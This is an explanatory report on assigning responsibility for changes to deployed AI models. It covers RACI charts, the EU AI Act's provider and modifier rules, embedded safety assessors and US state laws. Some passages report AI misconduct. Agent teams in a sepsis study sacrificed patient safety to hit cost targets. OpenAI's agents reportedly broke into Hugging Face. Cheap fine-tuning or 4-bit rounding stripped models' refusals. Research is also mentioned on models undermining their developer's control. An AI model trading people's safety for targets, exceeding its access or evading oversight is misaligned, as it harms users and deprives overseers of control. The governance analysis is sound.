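A person with an R (Responsible) does the work. The person with the A (Accountable) approves the result and answers for it. People with a C (Consulted) give advice before the decision, and those with an I (Informed) hear about it afterwards. One person can hold both the A and the R for a task. "Responsible" has a narrower meaning here than in moral philosophy. An engineer with an R has been given a task, but she is not necessarily to blame if something goes wrong.

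Management consultants were already drawing similar tables, called linear responsibility charts, in the 1950s. Project managers later made the four-letter version popular, though it is unclear who first used the name.

The main rule is that each task has exactly one accountable person (A), even if several people share responsibility for doing the work (R). If two managers both have to approve a compressed model, each may skip a careful check, assuming the other will do one. For the same reason, the A should be a person, not a committee.

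At the company in the medical case, the model owner is the manager responsible for the finished product, and the safety evaluator reports to someone outside the product teams.

| Task | Model owner | Training lead | Compression lead | Deployment lead | Independent safety evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set safety requirements | A | C | C | C | R |
| Train | I | A, R | C | I | C |
| Compress | I | C | A, R | C | C |
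| Configure serving | I | C | C | A, R | C |
| Approve release | A, R | C | C | C | C, can block |
| Monitor | I | I | I | A, R | C |
| Roll back | I | I | I | A, R | I |

The evaluator drafts the safety requirements because she knows what a test can measure, but the owner is accountable for them because he has to release a product that meets them. The training lead advises on compression because his team has the harmful test requests. The compression lead is kept informed about monitoring so that she knows when the filter is catching answers to requests the compressed model should have refused.

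The deployment lead can roll back to the previous version without asking anyone. A needless rollback might cost the company a day of higher computing bills, while waiting for the owner to wake up could leave a dangerous model running all night.

Under this chart, the evaluator could have blocked the 4-bit copy if it had been part of the first release, which would probably have prevented the user's injury. But companies often compress a model after release, and none of the seven rows requires anybody to test the new copy before it replaces the old one. The chart needs an eighth row, "accept a changed version". The compression lead and the evaluator would each have an R for testing, and the deployment lead would have the A, since her team has to run the copy and deal with the complaints. She would then have a clear right to reject a copy that arrives without refusal test results.

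### One owner for the model or one for each change

A single owner can look at the whole product, and anyone with a question knows whom to ask. But the owner may not understand the parts. Michael Teal approved the larger version of MCAS at Boeing without knowing that it relied on one sensor. Someone who owns only one change understands it much better, but if a company has only owners of this kind, nobody looks at the whole product, as at the start of the medical case.

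In the example chart, each lead is accountable for one change, and the model owner is accountable for the combination. This follows the rule of one A (accountable person), because the rule applies to each task rather than to the whole product.

The arrangement works only if the owner has a manageable number of combinations to oversee. With three compressed copies, four system prompts and two filters, a company could be running 24 products under one name. An owner who has to approve all 24 will probably start signing without reading. It would be better to let the owner limit the company to the few combinations the evaluator has time to test.

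### Who tests, and who can stop a release

The team that makes a change should test it first. The compression team, for example, knows which layers it rounded and can fix a fault quickly. But the team also wants to finish, so the evaluator should test the model again with requests the team has never seen.

Testing a model twice can be worse than testing it once if the compression team and the evaluator each rely on the other to catch problems. The company can reduce this risk by giving the two testers different jobs. The compression team looks for damage it can repair, and only the evaluator's result counts towards release.

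It is harder to decide whether the evaluator should only advise or be able to block a release. An evaluator with a veto doesn't suffer the consequences of a delay, so she may use it too freely. The owner may also stop thinking about safety once she has approved the model. But an adviser is easy to overrule when the release date is close. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching Challenger, and their managers withdrew the advice the same night.

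A good compromise is to let the evaluator block a release that breaks a limit the company wrote down beforehand. Only informing her of the decision (I) would give up the benefit of having her. The owner can't override her block. One named executive above them both can, but has to give the board written reasons. The owner is still the only person accountable (A) for release, because a pass from the evaluator permits a launch without requiring one.

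### How these charts fail

A chart can be complete on paper and still not work. Five common faults leave signs that a reviewer can look for.

| Fault | How it shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Two accountable people | Each thought the other had checked the copy | Split the task or choose one of them |
| Accountability without power to stop | The minutes record an objection, and the launch goes ahead on the planned date | Give that person a veto, or move the A to whoever really decides |
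| No row for the interface | Every task is finished, but nobody tested the parts together | Add a row for each handover |
| "Consulted" means "told" | Requests for comment go out after the decision | Record the advice and the reply before anyone can approve |
| A chart nobody updates | It names people who have left, or omits a step the company now takes every week | Have the owner confirm it whenever the version label changes |

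A responsibility chart marks the accountable person with an A whether or not they have the power to refuse a release. To check, a reviewer can ask that person when they last refused something and what happened next. If they have refused nothing in two years of weekly releases, either every release deserved approval or they have very little power.

A reviewer can usually detect false consultation by checking the dates. If the company announced a launch on Monday and asked the training lead for comments on Wednesday, it only informed her. To check whether the chart is outdated, the reviewer can pick the most recent change to the product and ask everyone in the relevant row what they did about it.

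### What happens when nobody has the job

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers and other practitioners in companies, universities and open-source projects. The participants readily acknowledged possible harms but nearly always thought that somebody at another point in the chain should deal with them. An engineer who built translation demonstrations expected the next engineer to know about bias, and placed the final responsibility on the client. A technical lead who was much closer to the customers was glad that programme managers kept him away from them.

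One participant did no work on responsible AI because nobody had allotted him time for it. Elsewhere, engineers filled in the ethics assessments. A user researcher who actually talked to customers thought he might have more to contribute, but the assessments weren't part of his role. Some teams gave contractors the paperwork, including the first draft of a model card, which describes a model's uses and limits.

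These interviews support naming people, but they also give a reason to be careful with charts. Widder and Nafus trace much of the problem to modularity, the habit of dividing software into parts that engineers can work on without knowing about the rest. A RACI chart divides people in much the same way. One remedy they consider is defining more clearly who does what, and they note that this would free developers from thinking about anything outside their own tasks. They also suggest strengthening the connections between people who work on different parts, for example by having customers ask suppliers harder questions. The chart's row for accepting a changed version helps a little with this, because it makes two teams discuss the same copy.

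The interviews took place some years ago, and companies have since created more specialised jobs. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Before about 2022, fairness tests and documentation often depended on a few enthusiasts. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated engineers, designers and policy analysts, and some companies now include good documentation in staff performance targets.

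Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. Specialists say they have too few colleagues and too little time, and that leaders resist their work when it might delay a launch. Having the job title evidently doesn't give them the time or authority to do the job. Some studies still find it unclear who owns the documentation.

The review by Deng and colleagues can't show whether naming the people responsible makes products safer, because they found 106 studies based on interviews and only two with controlled experiments. "Responsible AI" also covers privacy, fairness and many other topics, so few of the studies are about anything like a refusal test.

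### Diffusion of responsibility

Psychologists have run more controlled experiments on a related question, whether people are less likely to act when others could act instead, an effect they call diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 study, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom and then played them a recording of another participant apparently having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85 per cent of those who thought nobody else could hear it went for help, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening.

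If five people each help with a probability of 31 per cent, independently of one another, the victim's chance of getting help from at least one of them is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 per cent, almost the same as with a single potential helper. Similarly, a company that asks five people to "keep an eye on safety" may be little more likely to catch a problem than if it had asked one person.

Later evidence about public emergencies is more encouraging. Philpot and colleagues, in *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), studied security footage of 219 street conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander stepped in during about nine out of ten conflicts, and help was more likely when more people were present. But unlike a street fight, the fact that a compressed model has stopped refusing isn't visible until someone tests it, so the intercom experiment may be the closer comparison.

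### Naming a safety lead in teams of AI agents

The most direct test of different role assignments used AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of a project manager and eight coders on the same tasks. All the agents ran on the same model. The main task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

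The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27. At $4,000 per treatment and $500 per discharge, the average cost would be at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and money, and with three of the five models, teams gave up much more safety than single agents did. The share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and about 35 points lower with Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. For the two weaker models, the gaps were only about 1 and 5 points.

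Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways of assigning responsibility:

- Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap.
- Neither did telling coders to report every safety concern to the project manager.
- Adding reviewers did not reliably help either, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems and a coder could not finish without their approval.
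- Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, closed the gap on three of the five models.
- Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification, shared with all the coders, worked on all five.

The reviewers failed even though they had the power to veto. Each reviewed only one part, while the safety lead was responsible for the assembled system and could repair it. This suggests that an evaluator with a veto over a release should test the whole product, with its filter and instructions in place, and not just sign off each team's contribution.

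In a further analysis of why the lead helped, an AI model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the assembled program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The table shows each arrangement's gain over an ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught, before and after adjusting for those three behaviours.

| Arrangement | Total gain (points) | Gain left after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing (points) |
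|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Document and lead | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the lead's benefit disappears in the second column, so that benefit seems to have come from the team checking its work and acting on what it found. The document hardly changed those behaviours, but it apparently made the coders more cautious within their own parts, which would explain why the lead and the document worked better together. A company could copy this by giving every team the written safety requirements and making one person responsible for the assembled product.

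The results were weaker on a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. Having both a lead and a document was again the most reliable arrangement, but with Opus 4.6 the team still scored 8 points below a single agent. Testing, noticing and fixing explained part of the gap consistently on only one model.

Human teams may well respond differently, since an agent told to take charge of safety doesn't worry about annoying its manager or losing a bonus. All the agents were also versions of one model, Anthropic's Claude. On the sepsis task, greater safety cost more, because catching more cases required treating more patients. Still, a human organisation could run a similar comparison between its own teams quite cheaply. The finding that "everyone is responsible" achieved so little also fits the interviews and the intercom experiment.

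### Commitment 8 of the EU Code of Practice

A RACI chart is optional, but companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise in Commitment 8 to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk, from the board down to the teams that do the work.

| Responsibility | Who should hold it | Nearest role in the example chart |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of how the company manages risk | A board committee or another independent body | None |
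| Ownership, meaning day-to-day management of the risk and of serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers below them | Model owner and the three leads |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | An executive such as a chief risk officer | Safety evaluator, though at a lower rank |
| Assurance that the whole process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | None |

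A company that follows this pattern can presume it has met the requirement. It may choose another arrangement, but it would then have to show that its responsibilities are clearly defined.

Under the Code, the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run the research or product work that creates the risk. Otherwise, a head of product could end up assessing the danger of her own launch. The people who build and sell the model still own and manage its risk, because they can change it, and somebody separate checks on them, as in the example chart. For small companies, the Code calls for at least one executive with the monitoring task, but does not repeat the ban on combining it with product work.

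Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. For a compression lead, the information would include the harmful test requests.

Commitment 8 has a large gap when it comes to the problem of many hands. It arranges responsibility vertically, from the board through the executives to the operational managers, but failures in this field often occur between two teams at the same level. A company could fill all four roles and still have nobody to accept a compressed copy from the team that made it. The commitment also covers only systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so it normally wouldn't cover one user's question about two medicines. A company needs both the Code's roles and something like the RACI chart, with the lower rows of the Code's roles becoming the chart's columns.

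### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

The Code also requires each signatory's safety framework to describe how the company allocates these responsibilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers this in one page. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law. OpenAI Ireland Limited, the provider in the EU, is responsible for complying with the Code, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The page refers readers to an appendix of a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, for how OpenAI decides on deployment.

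This helps a regulator who needs to know which company to write to, but not an engineer who needs to know who must approve a 4-bit copy. In Bovens's terms, the framework makes the corporation answerable for everything, and it clearly assigns only one of the four responsibilities in Commitment 8, oversight. OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of a fuller framework, so the EU's AI Office may have seen more names than the public has.

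The framework is more specific about changes to its own text. It lists who may propose an update, including the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer and the General Counsel. The legal department oversees the process, important changes go to two boards, and OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days. A similar list for changes to a model would resolve most of the questions in this section.

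OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) partly assigns these roles. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence on a model and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, and a board committee provides oversight. In a RACI chart, the chief executive would be listed as accountable and the advisory group as consulted, without a veto.

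Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in May 2025, created a named post instead. The Responsible Scaling Officer approved decisions on training and deployment, received reports that the company had broken the policy, and had to tell the board about serious breaches. Employees knew whom to approach with a concern, which is an advantage over a framework that names legal entities. But in 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. A person who helps lead research seems a poor fit for the Code's separate monitoring role, although Anthropic could give that role to someone else.

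Both documents deal mainly with the largest decisions, such as whether to release a new model. An outsider can't learn from either company's public policy who accepts a compressed copy in routine work, though the companies may well record this in internal charts.

### Assessors from outside

Since the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside assessors work inside their companies, a step towards the external assurance that the Code mentions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can, however, require them to remove certain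 sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These arrangements are shorter and narrower. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

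Critics think this falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

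These limits matter when work passes between teams, because outsiders can learn about a bad handover only if they can speak to people on both sides or read their messages to each other. Transluce could find that OpenAI's tests are excellent without discovering that another team changes the model afterwards. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that testing only the final version of a model is not enough, because many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model, and some arise long before release. Its example is the attack in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

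On a RACI chart, the assessors would be listed as consulted at most. Their agreements let them inspect, ask questions and publish. A critical report could embarrass a company into changing a decision, but that is weaker than a veto and usually slower. In its principles for assessors, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is reasonable when a finding would help attackers, but it also means that the public may hear of a fault only after many people have used the model.

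The company remains accountable in any case. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the safety of Anthropic's models "remains our responsibility". It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them. Apollo's agreement at least lets Apollo explain publicly what it could and couldn't examine. Every assessor should insist on the same right, because readers could otherwise take a report on six weeks of work as approval of the whole company.

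### Whether role holders can speak up

People with a safety role have to be able to report bad news without losing their jobs. A dispute at OpenAI shows how difficult this can become when they report it to someone outside the organisation. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

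OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had done it. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

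The public record doesn't show which account is right. Even if OpenAI's is, other employees may now hesitate to tell an assessor something awkward, and a company that wants them to speak has to deal with that.

The Code offers limited help. The European Commission gives only examples of what a healthy risk culture might include, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who give information about systemic risks to the competent authorities. The second example probably would not protect an employee who spoke to METR, which is a private nonprofit.

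A company can prevent some such disputes by agreeing the rules before anyone has bad news to report. The chart could have a row for "inform outside assessors", with a named employee in the R cell and a written list of what that person may share without asking. Someone outside the product teams should decide doubtful cases within a day or two. The assessor should have a copy of the list, so that if the company later disciplines the employee, everyone can check whether the employee shared more than it allowed.

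## Finding the party that regulation holds accountable

A regulator first needs to know which company to hold accountable, and a role chart only shows who does what inside one company. The answer can be unclear when one firm trained a model, another rounded its weights to 4 bits and a third sold the product. The EU AI Act addresses this by giving each company a legal role with its own duties. A company that changes another company's model or product can take on a new role without realizing it.

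### Working out a role under the EU AI Act

The Act has separate rules for models and for the systems built on them. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks. The European Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Some systems are "high-risk", either because they have a sensitive purpose, such as hiring, exams or law enforcement, or because they are part of regulated products such as medical devices.

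In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amended articles appear in full in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and a company can find its role from them and the Commission's guidelines in five steps:

1. List every model and system the company supplies or uses, because it can have a different role for each.
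2. If it developed one of these, or had it developed, and supplies it under its own name, it is the provider. This holds even if the product is free or the company is outside the EU.
3. If it uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes, it is a deployer.
4. If it changed a general-purpose model that somebody else made, it is a downstream modifier. It becomes the provider of the changed model only if the change is significant.
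5. If a high-risk system is involved, check whether the company has done one of the three things in Article 25 that make it the provider.

Suppose a developer releases a model's weights, a hosting firm rounds them to 4 bits, an application builder sells a chatbot that runs on the rounded copy, and a clinic's staff use the chatbot.

| Company | Role for the model | Role for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
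| Developer | Provider | None |
| Hosting firm | Downstream modifier, almost certainly not provider | Supplier, usually with no role of its own |
| Application builder | None, if it leaves the weights alone | Provider |
| Clinic | None | Deployer |

The hosting firm made the change most likely to remove refusals, and it has the fewest duties.

The Commission also treats a builder as the provider of a model it hasn't modified if the developer has clearly ruled out any use of the model in the EU and the builder puts it into a European product anyway. It is less clear who the provider is when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service. The Commission would look at who controls the weights, among other things.

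Whether a chatbot is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends, so a user's question about combining two medicines doesn't make it high-risk. If the provider advertised it as a tool for checking drug combinations, it might well count as a medical device, and the high-risk rules could then apply.

### The three acts in Article 25

Article 25 lists three ways in which a distributor, deployer or other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

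- It puts its own name or trademark on the system, although a contract can divide the duties differently.
- It makes a "substantial modification" to the system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A company can become the provider of a high-risk system without making any technical change to the model. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a tool on it to filter job applicants. It is much less clear whether a company becomes a provider if it gives all its staff the chat system and some people in human resources use it to summarise CVs. Schnurr worries that a low threshold for becoming a provider would reclassify large numbers of ordinary deployers.

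A change counts as a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The conformity assessment is the process for showing that a system meets those requirements. The requirements include accuracy and robustness, so even a change that takes little work can qualify. For example, rounding a hiring system's model to 4 bits could be a substantial modification if the rounded copy ranked older applicants less accurately.

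Schnurr proposes that official guidance should list the kinds of changes that may alter a system's risk, such as distillation, system prompts that unlock new abilities, and replaced filters. He does not name quantization, but his criteria would cover a quantized copy whose bias or robustness had changed significantly. The Commission was still preparing its guidance when he wrote in June 2026. His paper was published by CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, but he alone is responsible for its contents.

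The words "foreseen or planned" give the first provider some control over who counts as the provider later. If its assessment covers rounding the model to 4 bits and sets limits for the result, a rounded copy within those limits is not a substantial modification. If the assessment doesn't cover rounding, a deployer who rounds the model may become the provider. Schnurr describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice, since it determines who has to do the next one.

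His hospital example shows a harder problem. One system estimates each patient's risk before an operation, and two others use that estimate to advise on anaesthesia and to set alarms on the ward. The first system's provider retrains it on newer patients, as planned, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. But the same score now refers to a different mix of patients, so the other two systems may be working outside their tested range. The combination may therefore be less safe even though no company has made a substantial modification.

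### What the first provider must hand over

When another company becomes the provider under Article 25, the first provider stops being the provider of that particular system. It must still cooperate. The original Act already required it to share necessary information and give reasonable technical access, and the amended Article 25(2) now specifies three things, where they are relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system complies
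- known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The last two would have helped in the invented medical case if the product had been high-risk and the teams had been separate companies. A developer that knew its model refused less often at 4 bits would have had to tell the new provider, but a developer that never tested a rounded copy would have had no known failure to report. Technical access may partly make up for this if it lets the new provider run the developer's own refusal tests, though the article does not specifically require the developer to share them.

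A first provider can avoid all of these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many suppliers of general chat systems will probably put this ban in their terms. They then don't have to help with uses they never intended, but a new provider who ignores the ban gets no help with a product that now needs more testing.

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of the models, tools or services inside it to agree in writing on the information, access and help the provider needs. The opt-out in the earlier paragraph does not apply to this requirement. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they publish the weights. It is unclear how a developer could sign an agreement with everyone who downloads its model.

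The EU also made breaches of both paragraphs punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies to settle in their contracts who handles testing, failure modes and model updates. A company that buys a hosted model would benefit most from a clause requiring the host to announce any change of precision before making it.

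### Which duties apply now

The amendments delayed most of the rules on high-risk systems, including Article 25, so neither the three acts nor the new handover duties bind anyone yet.

| Duties | Date |
|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices; support for staff's understanding of AI | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Providers of general-purpose models: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data, and risk assessment for the most capable models | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
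| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August 2026; bans on AI systems that make sexual images without consent or child abuse material | From 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | From 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems for listed purposes such as hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
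| High-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls the change that ends the exemption a substantial modification, though the amended article refers to "significant changes" in design. Under either wording, a company that compresses an old hiring system in 2028 should first check whether the change would bring the whole system under the new rules.

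From December 2027, a company that uses a high-risk hiring system will have to follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. These duties suit a deployer because they concern how people use the system. They don't require the deployer to find out whether the model inside it has changed.

### The one-third rule

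A separate test, which already applies, determines when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider. The Act doesn't define this point, so the Commission set the test in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025). That citation is to the official publication page, and PPC Land (2025) has the full text.

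Under the guidelines, whoever modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale danger that comes with the most capable models. The "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

For many language models, the number of operations in training is roughly 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. Each token takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to correct the weights afterwards. An 8-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

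6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations,

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³.

Now suppose a hosting firm rounds the model to 4 bits with a method that first runs some sample text through it. With 128 samples of 2,048 tokens each, that makes about 262,000 tokens. The method only makes predictions, so it takes about two operations per weight per token:

2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 262,000 ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁵ operations.

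The threshold is about 57 million times higher. It is debatable whether this work counts as training, but the result is the same either way.

| Change to the 8-billion-weight model | Operations | How far below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding with 262,000 sample tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁵ | 57 million times |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 500,000 times |
| Further training on 1 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 5,000 times |
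| Further training on 5 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²³ | At the threshold |

If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, it uses a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for others. Even the lower threshold is 8 million times the number of operations the rounding took.

The Commission chose a relative compute threshold to treat modifiers of small and large models equally, and it admits that few modifications currently reach it. The rule is easy to apply and spares thousands of small firms from paperwork. But the computing power used to modify a model is a very poor predictor of whether it will stop refusing harmful requests. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. The refusal rate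 of Kadadekar's compressed Llama fell by 62 percentage points without any further training.

A modifier that crosses the threshold takes on duties only for its modification, such as documenting what it changed and which data it used. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the changed model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines leave open whether several small changes count together toward the threshold, and advises modifiers to keep a running total.

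A different rule applies to the developer's own changes. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), they never create a new model, however much computing power they use. The Commission treats everything the developer does after the start of the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it names quantization and distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate. The rule also covers changes by an outside firm that compresses the model on the developer's behalf.

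A developer that rounds its own model's weights remains the provider of the rounded copy and has to keep the documentation up to date. For its most capable models, it must also keep assessing systemic risk. A host unconnected to the developer normally takes on no duties as a model provider if it does the same rounding, even though its copy may behave identically.

### Could lost refusals still count as a significant change?

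The guidelines could still cover a modifier far below the threshold, because one-third of the computing power is only an indication. The actual test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk change significantly. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes this as a case-by-case assessment, and Orrick also thinks computing power is not the only possible trigger.

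This probably makes no difference for the 8-billion-weight model. A rounded copy that refuses less is no more general or capable than the original. Its systemic risk has not changed either, because a model this size falls far below the 10²⁵ operations at which the law presumes such risk. The copy could give dangerous medical advice to thousands of people without meeting the test.

The argument is much stronger for an open-weight model above that level. Suppose the original refuses to help with biological weapons but a host's 4-bit copy does not. The model's abilities are the same, but the risk to the public has increased. As the guidelines are worded, the host could become the provider of a model with systemic risk after a few minutes of computing.

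The European Commission seems unlikely to treat those who modify a model as its providers often. Its FAQ says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original computing power, which is a narrower test than the one in the guidelines. The guidelines justify the threshold partly by assuming that the first provider could not have foreseen the effects of such a large modification. Developers can easily foresee that others will round their weights, so the same reasoning suggests that responsibility lies with the developer, who should have tested a rounded copy before release.

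Lawyers disagree somewhat about who is then responsible. Orrick infers that when a modification falls below the threshold, the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make, unless the modifier markets the result under its own name. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the modifier and the original provider may both have to comply. The Act does not require modifiers to tell the developer what they changed, so Orrick recommends contracts with reporting duties, rights to inspect and limits on modification. Such contracts are much harder to use with open weights, because strict terms can disqualify the developer from the Act's open-source exemptions.

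In 2025, Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg proposed a better test that combines a computing threshold with a check on whether the change creates or increases risks. Under this test, a host would have to consider refusals even if the rounding took little computing. The test is harder to apply than a computing threshold alone, but a host could start by comparing refusal rates before and after rounding. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Until it does, a host that rounds one of the most capable open models would be wise to keep a record of its refusal tests.

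### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations on the first training run and 2 × 10²⁵ on later training would exceed the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶.

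This applies no further down the chain than the EU rule does, although it looks stricter. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. A host that rounds the weights of another company's frontier model has used almost none, so it appears to fall outside the law.

SB 53 is more useful for changes inside the developer's company. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers, with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must also publish how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report. A company could count any drop of more than one percentage point in a model's refusal rate. It could instead choose a test based only on new abilities, which compression would almost never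 meet.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models distilled from frontier models, so it would have explicitly regulated one kind of compression. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that bring it close to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

In 2024 Colorado passed a law on discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. It gave duties to both developers and deployers, and anyone who deliberately and substantially modified a system counted as a developer. The legislature postponed the law and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one, due to apply from January 2027. The new law still requires developers to document their systems for deployers, and deployers to inform the people affected.

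The federal government has tried to override such laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would displace many of them. Neither step overrode a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. A company that sells in several states therefore has to check each state's definition of a developer, and should check again before each major release.

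### Three designs from other fields

Regulators of cars, aircraft and medical devices have also had to decide who is responsible for a product that keeps changing. Each field uses a rule that could apply to models.

| Design | Who answers | What happens after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity (Britain) | One company that accepts the role in advance | The same company must keep the vehicle safe |
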